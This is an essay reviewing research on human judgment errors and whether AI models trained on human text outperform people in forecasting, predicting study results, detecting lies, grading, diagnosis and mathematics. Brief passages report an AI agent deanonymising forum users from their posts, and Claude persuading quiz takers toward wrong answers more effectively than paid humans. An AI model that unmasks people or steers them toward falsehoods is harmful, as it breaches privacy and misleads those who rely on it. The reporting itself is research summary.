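Professionals who repeatedly make the same kind of judgment are often surprisingly inconsistent with one another. The behavioural economist Jason Collins describes measuring this as the difference between two people's judgments, expressed as a percentage of their average. If one underwriter prices an insurance policy at $9,000 and another at $15,000, the difference is 50%, and at least one of them must be wrong even if nobody knows the right price.

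strategy+business' *How noisy is your company* describes a test of this kind at an insurance company by two of the three authors of the book *Noise*. The median difference was 55% between underwriters pricing identical policies and 43% between claims adjusters assessing identical claims. When the authors asked 828 executives in various industries how much variation they expected in expert judgments, the median answer was 10%.

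Scientists also disagree about each other's papers. *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) combined 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts. Agreement between reviewers averaged 0.17, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If reviewers recommended accepting half of all papers, two of them would agree about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

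People are also too sure of what they know. In *Managerial Miscalibration* (2013), Ben-David, Graham and Harvey collected more than 13,300 forecasts of stock market returns from financial executives. The executives gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the actual return, but only 36% of the ranges contained it.

Other weaknesses come from limits on how much people can hold in mind or attend to. Cowan's review *The Magical Number 4 in Short-Term Memory* (2001) put the capacity of working memory at about four items. Multiplying two ten-digit numbers by the school method takes 100 single-digit multiplications, and the person has to keep track of the results. In a study by Schroter and colleagues (2008), 607 reviewers for a medical journal read a paper with nine major errors deliberately inserted. The reviewers found an average of 2.6. Some probably overlooked errors they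 would have recognised, and others may not have known enough to recognise them.

People also find it hard to tell who or what wrote a text. In *Human Heuristics for AI-Generated Language Are Flawed* (2023), Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman asked 4,600 people whether a person or a language model had written self-descriptions such as dating profiles. Participants were right about half the time, as they would have been by guessing. The study tested only this kind of attribution, and recognising a particular author may be easier or harder.

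Experts do somewhat better at predicting the results of studies. Luo and colleagues (2024) showed 171 neuroscientists pairs of abstracts, one real and one with the results altered. The neuroscientists picked the real one 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

| Task | How people did | For comparison | Likely main causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated professional judgment | Underwriters' prices for the same policy differed by 55% | Executives expected 10% | Noise |
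| Probability and confidence | 36% of "80%" ranges contained the result | 80% if people judged their uncertainty correctly | Shared bias, missing feedback |
| Lie detection | 54% right | About 68% for equations | Weak evidence, missing feedback, noise |
| Matching unfamiliar faces | Novices scored 76% | 97% for forensic laboratories | Missing feedback, differences in ability |
| Mental arithmetic and working memory | About four items in mind at once | A pocket calculator stores every digit it needs | Limited memory and speed |
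| Sustained attention and proofreading | 2.6 of 9 major errors found | 9 | Limited attention, gaps in knowledge |
| Attributing anonymous text | About 50% right on AI-written text | Experienced users of AI do far better | Lack of practice, shared bias |
| Predicting study results | 63% right | Best achievable score unknown | Limited time to read, lack of practice |

The causes assigned to these tasks are less certain than the scores, since few of the studies separated the causes and most of the tasks have more than one. Weak evidence differs from the other causes because it limits every judge, human or machine.

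### What imitation does to each kind of error

Noise should be the easiest weakness to remove. If 34% of the variation in reviewers' scores reflects differences between the papers and the rest is random, averaging ten independent reviews raises that share to 84%. (Bornmann and colleagues found a figure close to 34% on another measure of agreement.) A model that had learned to predict the average reviewer could give similarly consistent scores, but they would still be wrong wherever reviewers shared a preference, such as one for fashionable topics.

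The model also needs judgments to learn from. The web contains many opinions about books and films but few examples of different underwriters pricing the same policy. Noise in human judgment therefore gives a language model a chance to surpass people only if its training text contains enough of those judgments, or the reasoning behind them.

Averaging doesn't remove a bias that everyone shares. If ten executives each give a range 10 percentage points wide, the average range is also 10 points wide, however much their central estimates differ. A model that copies these overly narrow ranges will be overconfident too. But if it samples many central estimates at a temperature of 1, their spread will reflect how much the executives disagree, which no single executive's range shows. Lowering the temperature would lose this information, so the setting that gives the best single answer may be the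 wrong one for judging how uncertain that answer is.

Lie detection shows why it matters whether a model learns from what people do or from what they say they do. Levine (2018) notes that people everywhere believe that liars avoid eye contact. Yet *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011), which combined studies of the cues people use, found only a weak correlation (−0.15) between a speaker's eye contact and being judged a liar. People's judgments depended much more on whether the speaker seemed incompetent or ambivalent. The cues that influenced them largely matched the cues that distinguish lies from truths, and they failed mainly because even the valid cues are weak.

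The lens model equation from the work on models of judges gives a rough idea of how much imitation could gain here. If people weighted the valid cues perfectly, a noise-free model of their judgments would be as accurate as the best equation, at about 68%. That is well above people's 54%, but still wrong almost a third of the time. The estimate is probably optimistic, because people's weights match the best ones closely but not perfectly.

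However, a language model learns mostly from text, and much of the text about lying is advice. According to *Research on Non-verbal Signs of Lies and Deceit*, none of the popular non-verbal signs is reliable, and many training courses promote a theory that has no scientific support, that brief facial expressions reveal liars. Lie detection, like astrology, may be a subject on which the people who write most know least, and Cunningham expects imitators to do worse than the average person on such subjects. A model that follows the written advice could do worse than the people who wrote it, because they don't entirely follow it themselves.

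More accurate beliefs about how liars talk may not help people much either. In *I Told You So! Verbal cue beliefs are associated with truth detection* (Bogaard, Fieweger and Meijer, 2026), 246 participants said what they thought gives liars away and then judged true and false stories. Those with more accurate beliefs about verbal cues rated true stories as slightly more credible, but were no better at recognising false ones.

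Human limits of memory and speed need not apply to a machine, and often they don't apply to the text it imitates either. People who publish the answer to a long multiplication have usually used a calculator or at least paper, so an exact imitator of that text could beat people working in their heads, as with Yudkowsky's list of primes. Authors and editors also correct many mistakes before publication, so a model that predicts published text well should give a word's correct spelling a higher probability than a typical misspelling.

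Lapses of attention are harder to remove if the model learns from the reviewers instead of the corrected text. The medical reviewers found about 29% of the inserted errors. Suppose each error had the same 29% chance of being noticed. A model that imitated the reviewers exactly would also report each error 29% of the time at a temperature of 1. At a temperature close to zero, it would never report any of them, because most reviewers missed each one.

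Someone who collected every problem raised in five independent reviews would find 82% of the errors, along with any false alarms. Lapses of attention vary from person to person, as noise does, but removing them requires combining what different people notice rather than choosing the most common response.

Missing feedback is a problem for a model because people who never learned that they were wrong may have left their errors in the records it learns from. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014), officers at an Australian passport office compared students in front of them with photos on a screen, and wrongly accepted 14% of the photos that showed someone else. Real fraud might be harder to catch, because the photos in the study were only days old and the researchers had chosen the impostors from a small group of students.

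On a standard face-matching test, the passport officers scored 79.2%, no better than the general public's 81.3%. They averaged more than eight years in the job, but those with more experience did no better. White and colleagues note that officers rarely learn whether their decisions were right. A model trained on those decisions would treat an undetected fraud as a correct match. Averaging many officers' decisions would not expose the impostors who fooled most of them.

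Some officers got every answer right on some of the tests, while others scored below 70%. A model could do better by learning mainly from the good ones, but the records would identify them only if someone had checked their decisions. For people, White and colleagues recommend a simpler solution, which is to test applicants for the job and hire those who are good at it.

Lack of practice is easier to overcome if some people have had practice. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) recruited five people who often used AI for writing and asked them which of 300 articles were written by AI. Their majority vote was wrong on only one. So the people who did no better than guessing in the earlier experiments probably lacked experience, though the texts were different too. An imitator could surpass most people at this task by learning what the experienced few know, if those few write it down and their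 advice isn't lost among more common mistaken beliefs.

### Where the three views disagree

The table compares what the three views predict for a model trained only to imitate people.

| Main cause of human error | Imitation stops at the human level | Imitation averages people | Prediction takes more than human ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | The model is as inconsistent as people | The model beats most people early | The model beats most people once its answers are consistent |
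| Shared bias | The model copies it | The model copies it, and low temperatures strengthen it | The model can correct it if the text records outcomes |
| Limited memory, attention or speed | The model matches people who had tools and time | The same, with fewer slips but possibly more omissions | The model may go well beyond people with tools |
| Missing feedback | The model copies the errors | Scattered errors cancel and common ones remain | The model can improve if the outcomes appear elsewhere in the text |
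| Lack of practice | The model matches the people who wrote about the task | The model beats unpractised people if practised ones dominate the text | Predicting text gives the model practice that people lack |

Mental arithmetic is a poor test of the three views, because under all of them a model could beat people who have no calculator. Repeated professional judgment is a better test. If a model trained only to imitate people judges more accurately than they do, then imitation does not stop at the human level. That result would not show whether the averaging view or the prediction view is right, because both imply it.

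Judging confidence and predicting study results are better tests of whether a model only averages people or learns the causes behind what they write. Text contains many overconfident forecasts, but it also records what happened afterwards. A model that only averages people should repeat their overconfidence, while one that learns the causes should learn how often such forecasts fail. Journals publish the results of experiments but seldom what other scientists expected, so a model has few guesses to average. If it predicts new results better than experts do, it has probably learned something from the results themselves, though it may partly have learned which results get published, since journals tend to favour positive findings.

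## Forecasting as the best-measured test

Of the areas where people are weak, forecasting has the best record of when models passed different groups of people. Most people forecast poorly, partly because they are overconfident, but a few do it consistently well, so there is more than one human level to pass. Forecasts are scored against what actually happens instead of human labels, and outcomes that don't exist yet can't be in a model's training data.

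The psychologist Philip Tetlock popularised the term "superforecasters" for the rare people who keep beating the crowd in forecasting tournaments. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) note in *AIA Forecaster* that even experts are often poor at forecasting events in their own field.

### Scoring a forecast

A forecaster gives a probability, *p*, that an event will happen. The outcome, *o*, is 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. The Brier score is the average of (*p* − *o*)² over all the questions, so lower is better. Someone who says 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

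Exaggerating confidence doesn't help. A forecaster who believes an event is 80% likely can expect a score of 0.16 by saying so and a worse score, 0.20, by claiming to be certain.

Scores also depend on how hard the questions are, so they are most informative when everyone answers the same ones. On 498 questions from July 2024, the public's median forecast scored 0.145 and the superforecasters' median forecast scored 0.111. Those scores are 42% and 56% of the way from the score for always saying 50% to a perfect score, which nobody can expect to reach.

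### Past the public, then level with superforecasters

Those questions came from ForecastBench, an ongoing comparison of people and AI systems run by the Forecasting Research Institute. According to *How well can large language models predict the future?* by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, ForecastBench poses 500 new questions every two weeks. Half are dataset questions, which software generates from records such as inflation rates and counts of riots. The other half are market questions, taken from forecasting platforms and prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. One market question was whether a person would set foot on Mars by 2030.

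In 2024, the public's median forecast ranked second, behind the superforecasters and ahead of every model. By October 2025 it had fallen to 22nd. The best model then, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 0.101 adjusted for question difficulty, where lower is better, compared with 0.131 for the older GPT-4 and 0.081 for superforecasters. Bastani and colleagues extended the trend linearly and projected that models would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% confidence interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

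AI systems probably matched superforecasters a few months earlier than expected. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, reports that AI systems had matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May. By July, a system from Cassi AI had become the first to rank above superforecasters on market questions.

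The institute tested whether the gaps in overall accuracy could be due to chance. The one-sided p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if the two sides were equally accurate, was 0.41 for Cassi's system, 0.15 and 0.16 for two from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. All four are well above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the data don't show a difference between these systems and superforecasters, though they don't prove that the systems are as good either.

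### Professionals against bots

*FutureEval Spring Results* describes how Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs its contests between professionals and bots. For each contest, Metaculus collects new forecasts from ten people with excellent records on the platform. They get three days for each question and can discuss it with one another, but the bots can't see their forecasts. Metaculus picks the ten best bots by their results on other questions, then combines each team's forecasts, usually by taking the median.

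For a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is 100 × ln(b/p), where b is the probability the bots gave to the actual outcome and p is the probability the professionals gave it. If the bots say 60%, the professionals say 66% and the event happens, the bots score −9.5.

The bots averaged between −8.9 and −20.0 in the four contests from mid-2024 to mid-2025, then −1.25 in spring 2026. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the professionals won the next contest by only 0.26 points a question, roughly the difference between giving the actual outcome a probability of 60.2% and 60%. The two-sided p-value was 0.935, so the contest provides almost no evidence that either team was better. But a moderate true lead for either team, of about six points based on the p-value, would also fit the data.

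Four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring. But the two teams were almost level both times, so combining forecasts must have helped the bots more. One likely reason is that the professionals had already seen each other's forecasts, which left fewer independent errors to cancel.

Bots have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, a larger contest. The forecaster Robert de Neufville, who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he reports that bots held five of the top ten places, including first, late in the Summer 2026 Cup. He now thinks bots are nearly as good as the best people, but he considers these results less rigorous than those of a head-to-head contest.

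### Is the human baseline fair?

The superforecasters on ForecastBench made their predictions once, in July 2024, and later AI systems have answered different questions. The adjustment for difficulty makes a comparison possible, but the Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that it becomes less reliable over time. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* argues that this isn't a fair contest. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, but its criticisms are specific. The superforecasters worked mostly alone, although earlier research found that teams do better than individuals, and they updated their forecasts little. The company's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* adds that about eight superforecasters answered each question, while even Good Judgment's most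 basic projects use at least 16.

The Metaculus contests largely meet these objections. The professionals make new forecasts each season and can work together. People were well ahead in these contests until mid-2025 but not in either 2026 contest, although Good Judgment cited the contests in July 2026 as evidence that people still were. The remaining weakness is that the questions are short-term, so the results may not apply to forecasts years ahead.

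The human baseline also now includes some help from AI. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of Metaculus's own analyses and outside research, notes that professional forecasters use language models. In one experiment with 991 people, an assistant built on GPT-4 Turbo improved forecasting accuracy by 24% to 28%.

ForecastBench also makes the human level harder to reach by scoring the superforecasters on their group's median forecast, which usually does better than most of the group's members. A model that equals that score has probably already passed the typical superforecaster. In Cunningham's terms, this is closer to the medium sense of beating people than the weak one. However, the leading AI entries also combine many forecasts, so neither score comes from a single forecaster.

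The mix of questions matters more. Dataset questions suit machines because answering them well often means looking up a long series of numbers and calculating how often something has happened before. Market questions are supposed to require more judgment about unusual events, but Good Judgment points out that some, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, resemble dataset questions. In the spring Metaculus contest, the bots beat the professionals on numerical questions and lost on the other two types, but there were too few questions to be confident about this pattern.

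### Forecasting or copying the market?

Entrants on ForecastBench's main leaderboard see the market price for each market question, which is itself a forecast. GPT-4.5 mostly copied it. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices, and half were within 0.5 percentage points of them. On 76 market questions from the 2024 round, the price alone scored 0.097 and the public's median forecast scored 0.104 (lower is better), so a model could beat the public on these questions by copying the price.

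*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined 527 entries with enough resolved market questions to test. Of these, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market price on the day forecasts were due, and none was significantly more accurate after a correction for the number of tests. This is a demanding standard because the price entrants had seen was ten days older. But about three-quarters of the 273 entries on the leaderboard also did no better than if they had repeated that older price.

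Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest to beating the market. Each passed the test on its own, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017. About two entries would pass by luck, but others had singled out these two before Dominus ran the analysis, so luck is a less likely explanation. The superforecasters had seen the prices too. On their 57 resolved market questions, they scored 0.083 and the market scored 0.100.

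Good Judgment also cites a Financial Times test in which an AI system matched the market on Federal Reserve interest rate decisions but relied heavily on market prices. Before the September 2025 meeting, superforecasters were certain of a rate cut, while the market-implied probability was in the low 90s and the AI's forecast was at times below 90%. The superforecasters were right, but this is weak evidence that they forecast better, because the Brier score for a correct forecast at 90% is only 0.01 worse than for one at 100%.

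A system can also be less accurate than the market and still add information that the market price lacks. Alur and colleagues, who work at the investment firm Bridgewater, tested their own system on 1,610 questions from busy prediction markets. Without access to the prices, it scored 0.126, compared with 0.111 for the market. A mixture of about one-third system and two-thirds market scored 0.106, better than either, an improvement that copying the market would not have produced.

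### What a language model needed to catch up

A language model is a poor forecaster on its own. ForecastBench runs its own models without search tools, with and without market prices. Dominus reports the results for market questions on a scale where always forecasting 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. The models typically scored 51.5 without the market price and 68.1 with it. Submitting the market price as the forecast would have scored 70.9.

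In Alur and colleagues' more accurate system, the AIA Forecaster, ten copies of a model research each question separately, choosing new searches based on what they find. Another copy, the supervisor, looks for disagreements between their forecasts and runs more searches to settle them. It replaces the average of the ten forecasts only if it is highly confident in the change. The system then applies a statistical correction. On the 498 questions from 2024, it scored 0.108, slightly better than the superforecasters' 0.111, though the difference was not statistically significant. OpenAI's o3 model scored 0.122 without these additions.

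The table gives the effect of each part in separate tests on those questions.

| Part | Brier score without it | Brier score with it |
|---|---|---|
| Search | 0.123 | 0.114 |
| Averaging ten forecasts instead of using one | 0.118 | 0.114 |
| Supervisor, compared with a simple average | 0.114 | 0.113 |
| Statistical correction of the average | 0.114 | 0.108 |

The correction is necessary because the models' probabilities are too close to 50%. Alur and colleagues suspect that this caution comes from training on human ratings. The correction, called Platt scaling, multiplies the logarithm of the odds by a constant *d*:

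ln[p′ / (1 − p′)] = d · ln[p / (1 − p)]

Here *p* is the original forecast and *p′* is the corrected one. With d = √3, the value they used, 60% becomes 67%, 80% becomes 92%, and 50% stays the same. The correction improves forecasts on the right side of 50% and worsens those on the wrong side, so it helps only a system that is usually right.

These figures come from backtesting, in which a system forecasts events that have already happened, so search results can give away the answer. Alur and colleagues estimated that about 1.65% of their results did so. When they gave the system no credit for questions with several suspicious results, its score before the supervisor and correction worsened only from 0.1159 to 0.1166. Metaculus's review still doesn't accept backtests as proof of parity with superforecasters. In a live test on 64 markets, the system scored 0.100 with search and 0.361 without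 it, which is worse than always saying 50%. The market scored 0.111, but 64 questions were too few to show whether the system or the market was better.

The benefit of search supports de Neufville's explanation of why the bots improved. He thinks their judgment is generally worse than people's, but that they make up for it by doing research in half an hour that would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic. If he is right, people lose partly because their time is limited, and that human limit has nothing to do with imitation.

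### Noise and shared bias in the forecasts

The public's forecasts suggest how accurate an imitator could become through averaging alone. About 49 people answered each question, enough to cancel most of the noise, but their median was still much less accurate than the superforecasters'. A model that only reproduced the public's median would have been no more accurate. Most of the gap must therefore come from shared bias or missing information.

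The leading systems got further, but we can't tell from this whether imitation can get that far. They may have learned from better-informed writers, and they also had reinforcement learning, access to current news and a correction that imitation training doesn't supply.

In the AIA Forecaster, averaging forecasts from several copies reduced the system's own noise, which arises because each copy searches differently and samples its answer at random. Most of the benefit came from the first five forecasts. Correcting the copies' shared bias then improved the score by about 0.006, compared with 0.004 for averaging.

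Groups of people can have a similar bias. The superforecasters' median forecasts were also too cautious, and the best value of *d* for them was 1.72, almost exactly √3. A group's median can be too cautious even if its members are overconfident. When several people each have different evidence that an event is likely, their combined evidence may justify a higher probability than any of them gave, but the median can't exceed the highest individual forecast.

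Averaging more bots doesn't reliably help either. In the summer Metaculus contest, a team of the ten best bots scored −0.26 against the professionals, but a team of all 274 scored −12.08. The weaker bots evidently shared biases, because independent errors around the right probabilities would mostly have cancelled.

The bots and the best human forecasters may share some of these biases. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), both have underestimated the speed of AI progress every year. Alexander's example is that in summer 2026 they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year. Some experts doubt that the pattern is real. If people and bots do share this bias, combining their forecasts won't remove it, and a model could equal superforecasters overall while repeating their mistakes about AI.

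## Do models pass people first where people are weakest?

Human weakness can't fully explain which tasks models master first. Most people forecast poorly, but the best AI systems did not match the best human forecasters until 2026. Results are also mixed in other areas where people do poorly. By 2024, language models were better than neuroscientists at predicting the results of neuroscience studies, but in 2026 they were still about as bad as people at spotting lies. That same year, AI systems solved mathematical problems that the best mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

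### Predicting the results of studies

*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) compared 15 language models with 171 neuroscientists on BrainBench, a test of 200 pairs of abstracts. The task was to tell the real abstract in each pair from an altered version. A model's answer was whichever abstract it assigned the higher probability. The neuroscientists were right 63% of the time. The models averaged 81.4%, and every one of them beat the average neuroscientist. Counting only people in the top fifth for self-rated expertise on a given pair raised the human score to just 66.2%.

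This is the clearest case of models surpassing people through imitation alone. Some of the models were base models, which did better than the versions developers had trained further for conversation. As the prediction view implies, the models presumably learned from published results, not from averaging scientists' guesses.

The errors also suggest that the models were not just less noisy versions of the experts, which should have had trouble with the same pairs as the experts did. The correlation between how hard a pair was for people and how hard it was for a model averaged only 0.15, compared with 0.75 between two models. Random variation in people's answers probably accounts for some of that difference.

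Luo and colleagues also checked for shortcuts and found no sign that the models had memorised the abstracts. The models did much worse when they saw only the altered sentences, so they must have been using the rest of the abstract, including the methods. In *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024), models trained on text in reverse order also did very well on BrainBench, so the ability doesn't seem to depend on processing text as people do.

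Choosing between two finished abstracts is easier than predicting a result from scratch. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) contains 405 questions about experiments in physics, chemistry and biology, drawn from papers published after March 2025. Some questions were multiple choice, while others required a number or a written prediction. Fifteen models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, scored between 14% and 26%, and human experts scored about 20%.

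The best models were slightly more accurate overall, but the experts were much better at knowing which results they could predict. The experts' accuracy was about 5% on results they thought nobody could predict without doing the experiment, and about 80% on those they considered most predictable. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% however predictable they rated the result. A laboratory deciding which experiments to skip would therefore do better to ask the experts.

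On BrainBench, by contrast, the models were right more often when they were more confident. Luo and colleagues calculated confidence from the models' probabilities, whereas Sehwag and colleagues asked the models to state it. A model's probabilities may contain information that its stated confidence does not.

GPT-4 predicted the results of social science experiments about as accurately as the pooled forecasts of a group of people. In *Large language models can predict results social science experiments*, Ashokkumar and colleagues had it simulate how Americans would respond in 70 survey experiments. The effects it predicted correlated strongly with the real ones but were systematically too large.

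Experiments on AI itself are harder to predict. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, collected pairs of competing ideas from conference papers, such as two ways of getting past a chatbot's safety rules, and asked which had performed better. GPT-4.1 scored about 51%. A model that guessed at random each time would have scored 25%, because each question was asked twice, with the ideas in either order, and an answer counted as correct only if the model was right both times. Wen and colleagues describe GPT-4.1's score as no better than guessing, which therefore seems too harsh.

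After training on 6,000 older pairs labelled with the winner, GPT-4.1 scored 77% on 1,585 new ones. Twenty-five researchers in natural language processing, five to a topic, also judged 45 of the pairs. Their majority votes were right on 22 pairs (48.9%), while the trained system was right on 29 (64.4%). Using the best researcher's answers on each topic instead of the majority vote would have raised the human total to 27, only two fewer than the system's. But Wen and colleagues identified the best researchers by their scores on these same pairs, which inflates that total.

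The trained system learned from outcomes rather than people's judgments, as Meehl's formulas did, so it isn't evidence about imitation. Outcome labels can make up for a model's small size. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), small models trained on such labels matched or beat leading general-purpose ones.

### Spotting lies

*Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (Markowitz and Levine, 2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash on 700 texts, including hotel reviews, court testimony and interviews with students who denied cheating. The models were right 54.6% of the time. The study did not have people judge the same texts, but the models' score is almost identical to the 54% that Bond and DePaulo found for people.

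Each model had instructions to apply one of seven theories of deception, and in half the trials it also received passages from publications about that theory. The passages made no difference to accuracy, and the choice of theory made little. But the models judged 88% of the texts truthful under one theory and 32% under another.

Some of this guidance made the models less accurate. When given a theory about two-way conversation, they judged one set of cheating interviews correctly only about 30% of the time, so the opposite verdicts would have been right about 70% of the time. The transcripts included only one side of each conversation, which put the theory at a disadvantage. Still, the result fits the earlier worry that a model could do worse than people by following what people write about lying.

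Programs trained on texts labelled as true or false do better. Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026), in *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, combined results from 3,653 of them and estimated their accuracy at 74.4%, compared with 50% for guessing. Large language models were no better than simple statistical methods. Trained people who score statements against a checklist reach about 70%, and Loconte and colleagues suspect that no one will get much above 75% with current research methods.

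Even the 74.4% figure may be too high. Programs were about five percentage points less accurate when researchers tested them on a different dataset from the one they had learned from, and most researchers didn't run that test. Only one report in eight used statements whose truth the researchers could fully verify.

General-purpose language models are thus bad at detecting lies, as people are. Unlike the labelled examples, ordinary text rarely indicates which of its statements were lies, so a model trained to imitate it has little to learn from except people's opinions.

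### Identifying writers

Recent work on identifying people from their writing compares models with people mainly on time and cost, not measured accuracy. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) found 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. They summarised each user's posts, removed names and other direct identifiers, and gave the summary to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent named 226 people correctly and 25 incorrectly, and mostly declined to guess for the rest.

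Running the agent cost between $1 and $4 per profile. Lermen and colleagues think that a skilled investigator would recognise the same clues but might need hours to follow them up. They note that Staab and colleagues made the same point earlier. If so, the model is cheaper and faster than the investigator but may have no better judgment. The users in the test were also easy targets, since people who link to their LinkedIn profiles aren't trying to hide.

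People do badly at the related task of telling whether a person or a model wrote something. In *Stylometry can reveal artificial intelligence authorship, but humans struggle*, only 31.5% of participants recognised human-written Japanese texts as human, though statistical analysis of writing style could distinguish them from model-written texts. The machine's advantage here comes from that analysis rather than from learning to imitate people.

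### Diagnosis and grading

Doctors often disagree about the same patient, so a model trained to imitate them might gain a lot from being more consistent. In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's o1 and two experienced doctors the written records of 76 emergency patients at a Boston hospital. Two other doctors scored the suggested diagnoses without knowing which came from a model.

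| Information available | o1 | First doctor | Second doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| On arrival | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| After an emergency doctor's examination | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| On admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The figures are the share of patients for whom the suggestions included the right diagnosis or one very close to it. By the last stage, o1 was ahead of the better doctor by only two patients. Two doctors are a small comparison group, and they worked from records without seeing the patients. A 2024 draft by the same team, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, had a bolder title than the published version.

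A larger group of less experienced doctors also scored lower than models. In *Performance evaluation of large language models*, 15 junior emergency doctors averaged 77.5% on 154 real cases at a Chinese hospital, while DeepSeek-V3 scored 90.0%.

These studies measured accuracy, not consistency. To measure consistency, Brodeur and colleagues used five cases in which 553 clinicians had estimated how likely a patient was to have a disease before and after a test. The clinicians' estimates varied far more than those of GPT-4 or o1-preview, an early version of o1. But this compares variation among hundreds of people with variation among one model's repeated answers. Comparing the clinicians with many different models would be fairer.

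*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) makes a comparison of this kind for grading. Twelve models graded essays in Portuguese, and 11 of them also graded essays in English, scoring each essay three times. A model usually gave an essay a similar score each time, but the models differed greatly in strictness. On the Portuguese essays, the strictest and most lenient models were 219 points apart on a 1,000-point scale.

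On the English essays, the models' strictness differed by 15% to 33% of the score range, compared with about 1% for two trained human graders. The widest gap among 11 graders will usually be larger than the gap between two, but after adjusting for this, Sunkavalli still found that strictness varied 8 to 15 times as much among the models as between the human graders.

The models were also less accurate than a second trained grader on three of the four sets of English essays. Averaging several scores from the same model didn't fix this, because it removed only the small variation in that model's own scores. If a school used one strict model for everyone, it would remove the noise caused by some students getting harsher graders than others, but it would introduce a shared bias that made every mark too low.

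Many human graders are less reliable than Sunkavalli's. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) cites an experiment by Messer and colleagues in which 28 graders in computing education used the same marking guide and hardly agreed at all. *BenGER* (2026) reports that in German law, reviewers' highest and lowest marks for the same answer were 23.9 points apart on average, and that an AI grader's marks averaged almost exactly the same as theirs. Models may therefore be a better choice than untrained graders but a worse one than trained graders.

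A model that gives the same scores when asked again can still make judgments that are inconsistent with each other. In *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency* (2026), experts and models rated how well each person in a set of disability cases functioned and decided whether to grant certain benefits. Neither group's decisions were significantly related to its ratings, so the models seem to have reproduced a human weakness.

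### Persuasion

Part of the weakness in persuasion lies with the people being persuaded, who often can't tell whether advice is honest. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, had people take a quiz while chatting with an adviser. On each question, the adviser argued for either the right or wrong answer. Some advisers were people paid for succeeding, and the others were Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

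Each question had two possible answers, and the adviser argued for one chosen at random, so someone who ignored the adviser would pick that answer half the time on average. Quiz takers picked it 67.5% of the time with Claude and 59.9% with a human adviser. Measured from the 50% baseline, Claude had nearly twice the influence.

Claude's lead over human advisers was 10.3 percentage points when arguing for wrong answers and 3.5 when arguing for right ones. Quiz takers chose the right answer more than 85% of the time when either Claude or a person recommended it, which left less room for a difference.

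Liu and colleagues randomly assigned quiz takers a human adviser or Claude, so both faced equally persuadable people. The quiz takers' weakness therefore explains why persuasion worked, but not why Claude was better at it. An analysis of the messages suggests that Claude sounded more certain than the human advisers. Claude's influence declined during the quiz, but theirs did not.

The human advisers were ordinary participants in online studies, and professional salespeople or campaigners might have done better. The result also doesn't hold in every study. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models and people differed by only 0.02 standard deviations on average, though results varied widely between studies. These comparisons date from 2025 or earlier, so they may understate what current models can do.

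### Where people are strong

Models have also moved ahead in fields where people do well. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours. Credit is disputed, because the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by Buckmaster and a colleague. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

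In December, Anthropic published a short proof that settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces. One of the company's internal models found the argument, according to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (*Matemáticas y sus fronteras*, December 2026). Computer programs have checked both proofs.

Judged by whether a simple device can do the same work, people are weak at arithmetic but strong at mathematics, since no simple device can find proofs like these. Moravec might still have counted mathematics among human weaknesses, because it is abstract reasoning. The timing also fits poorly with the idea that models pass people first where people are weakest. AI systems had only just matched superforecasters when they beat the world's best mathematicians to a famous result. But these are a few successes that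 companies chose to publish, not an average over many problems.

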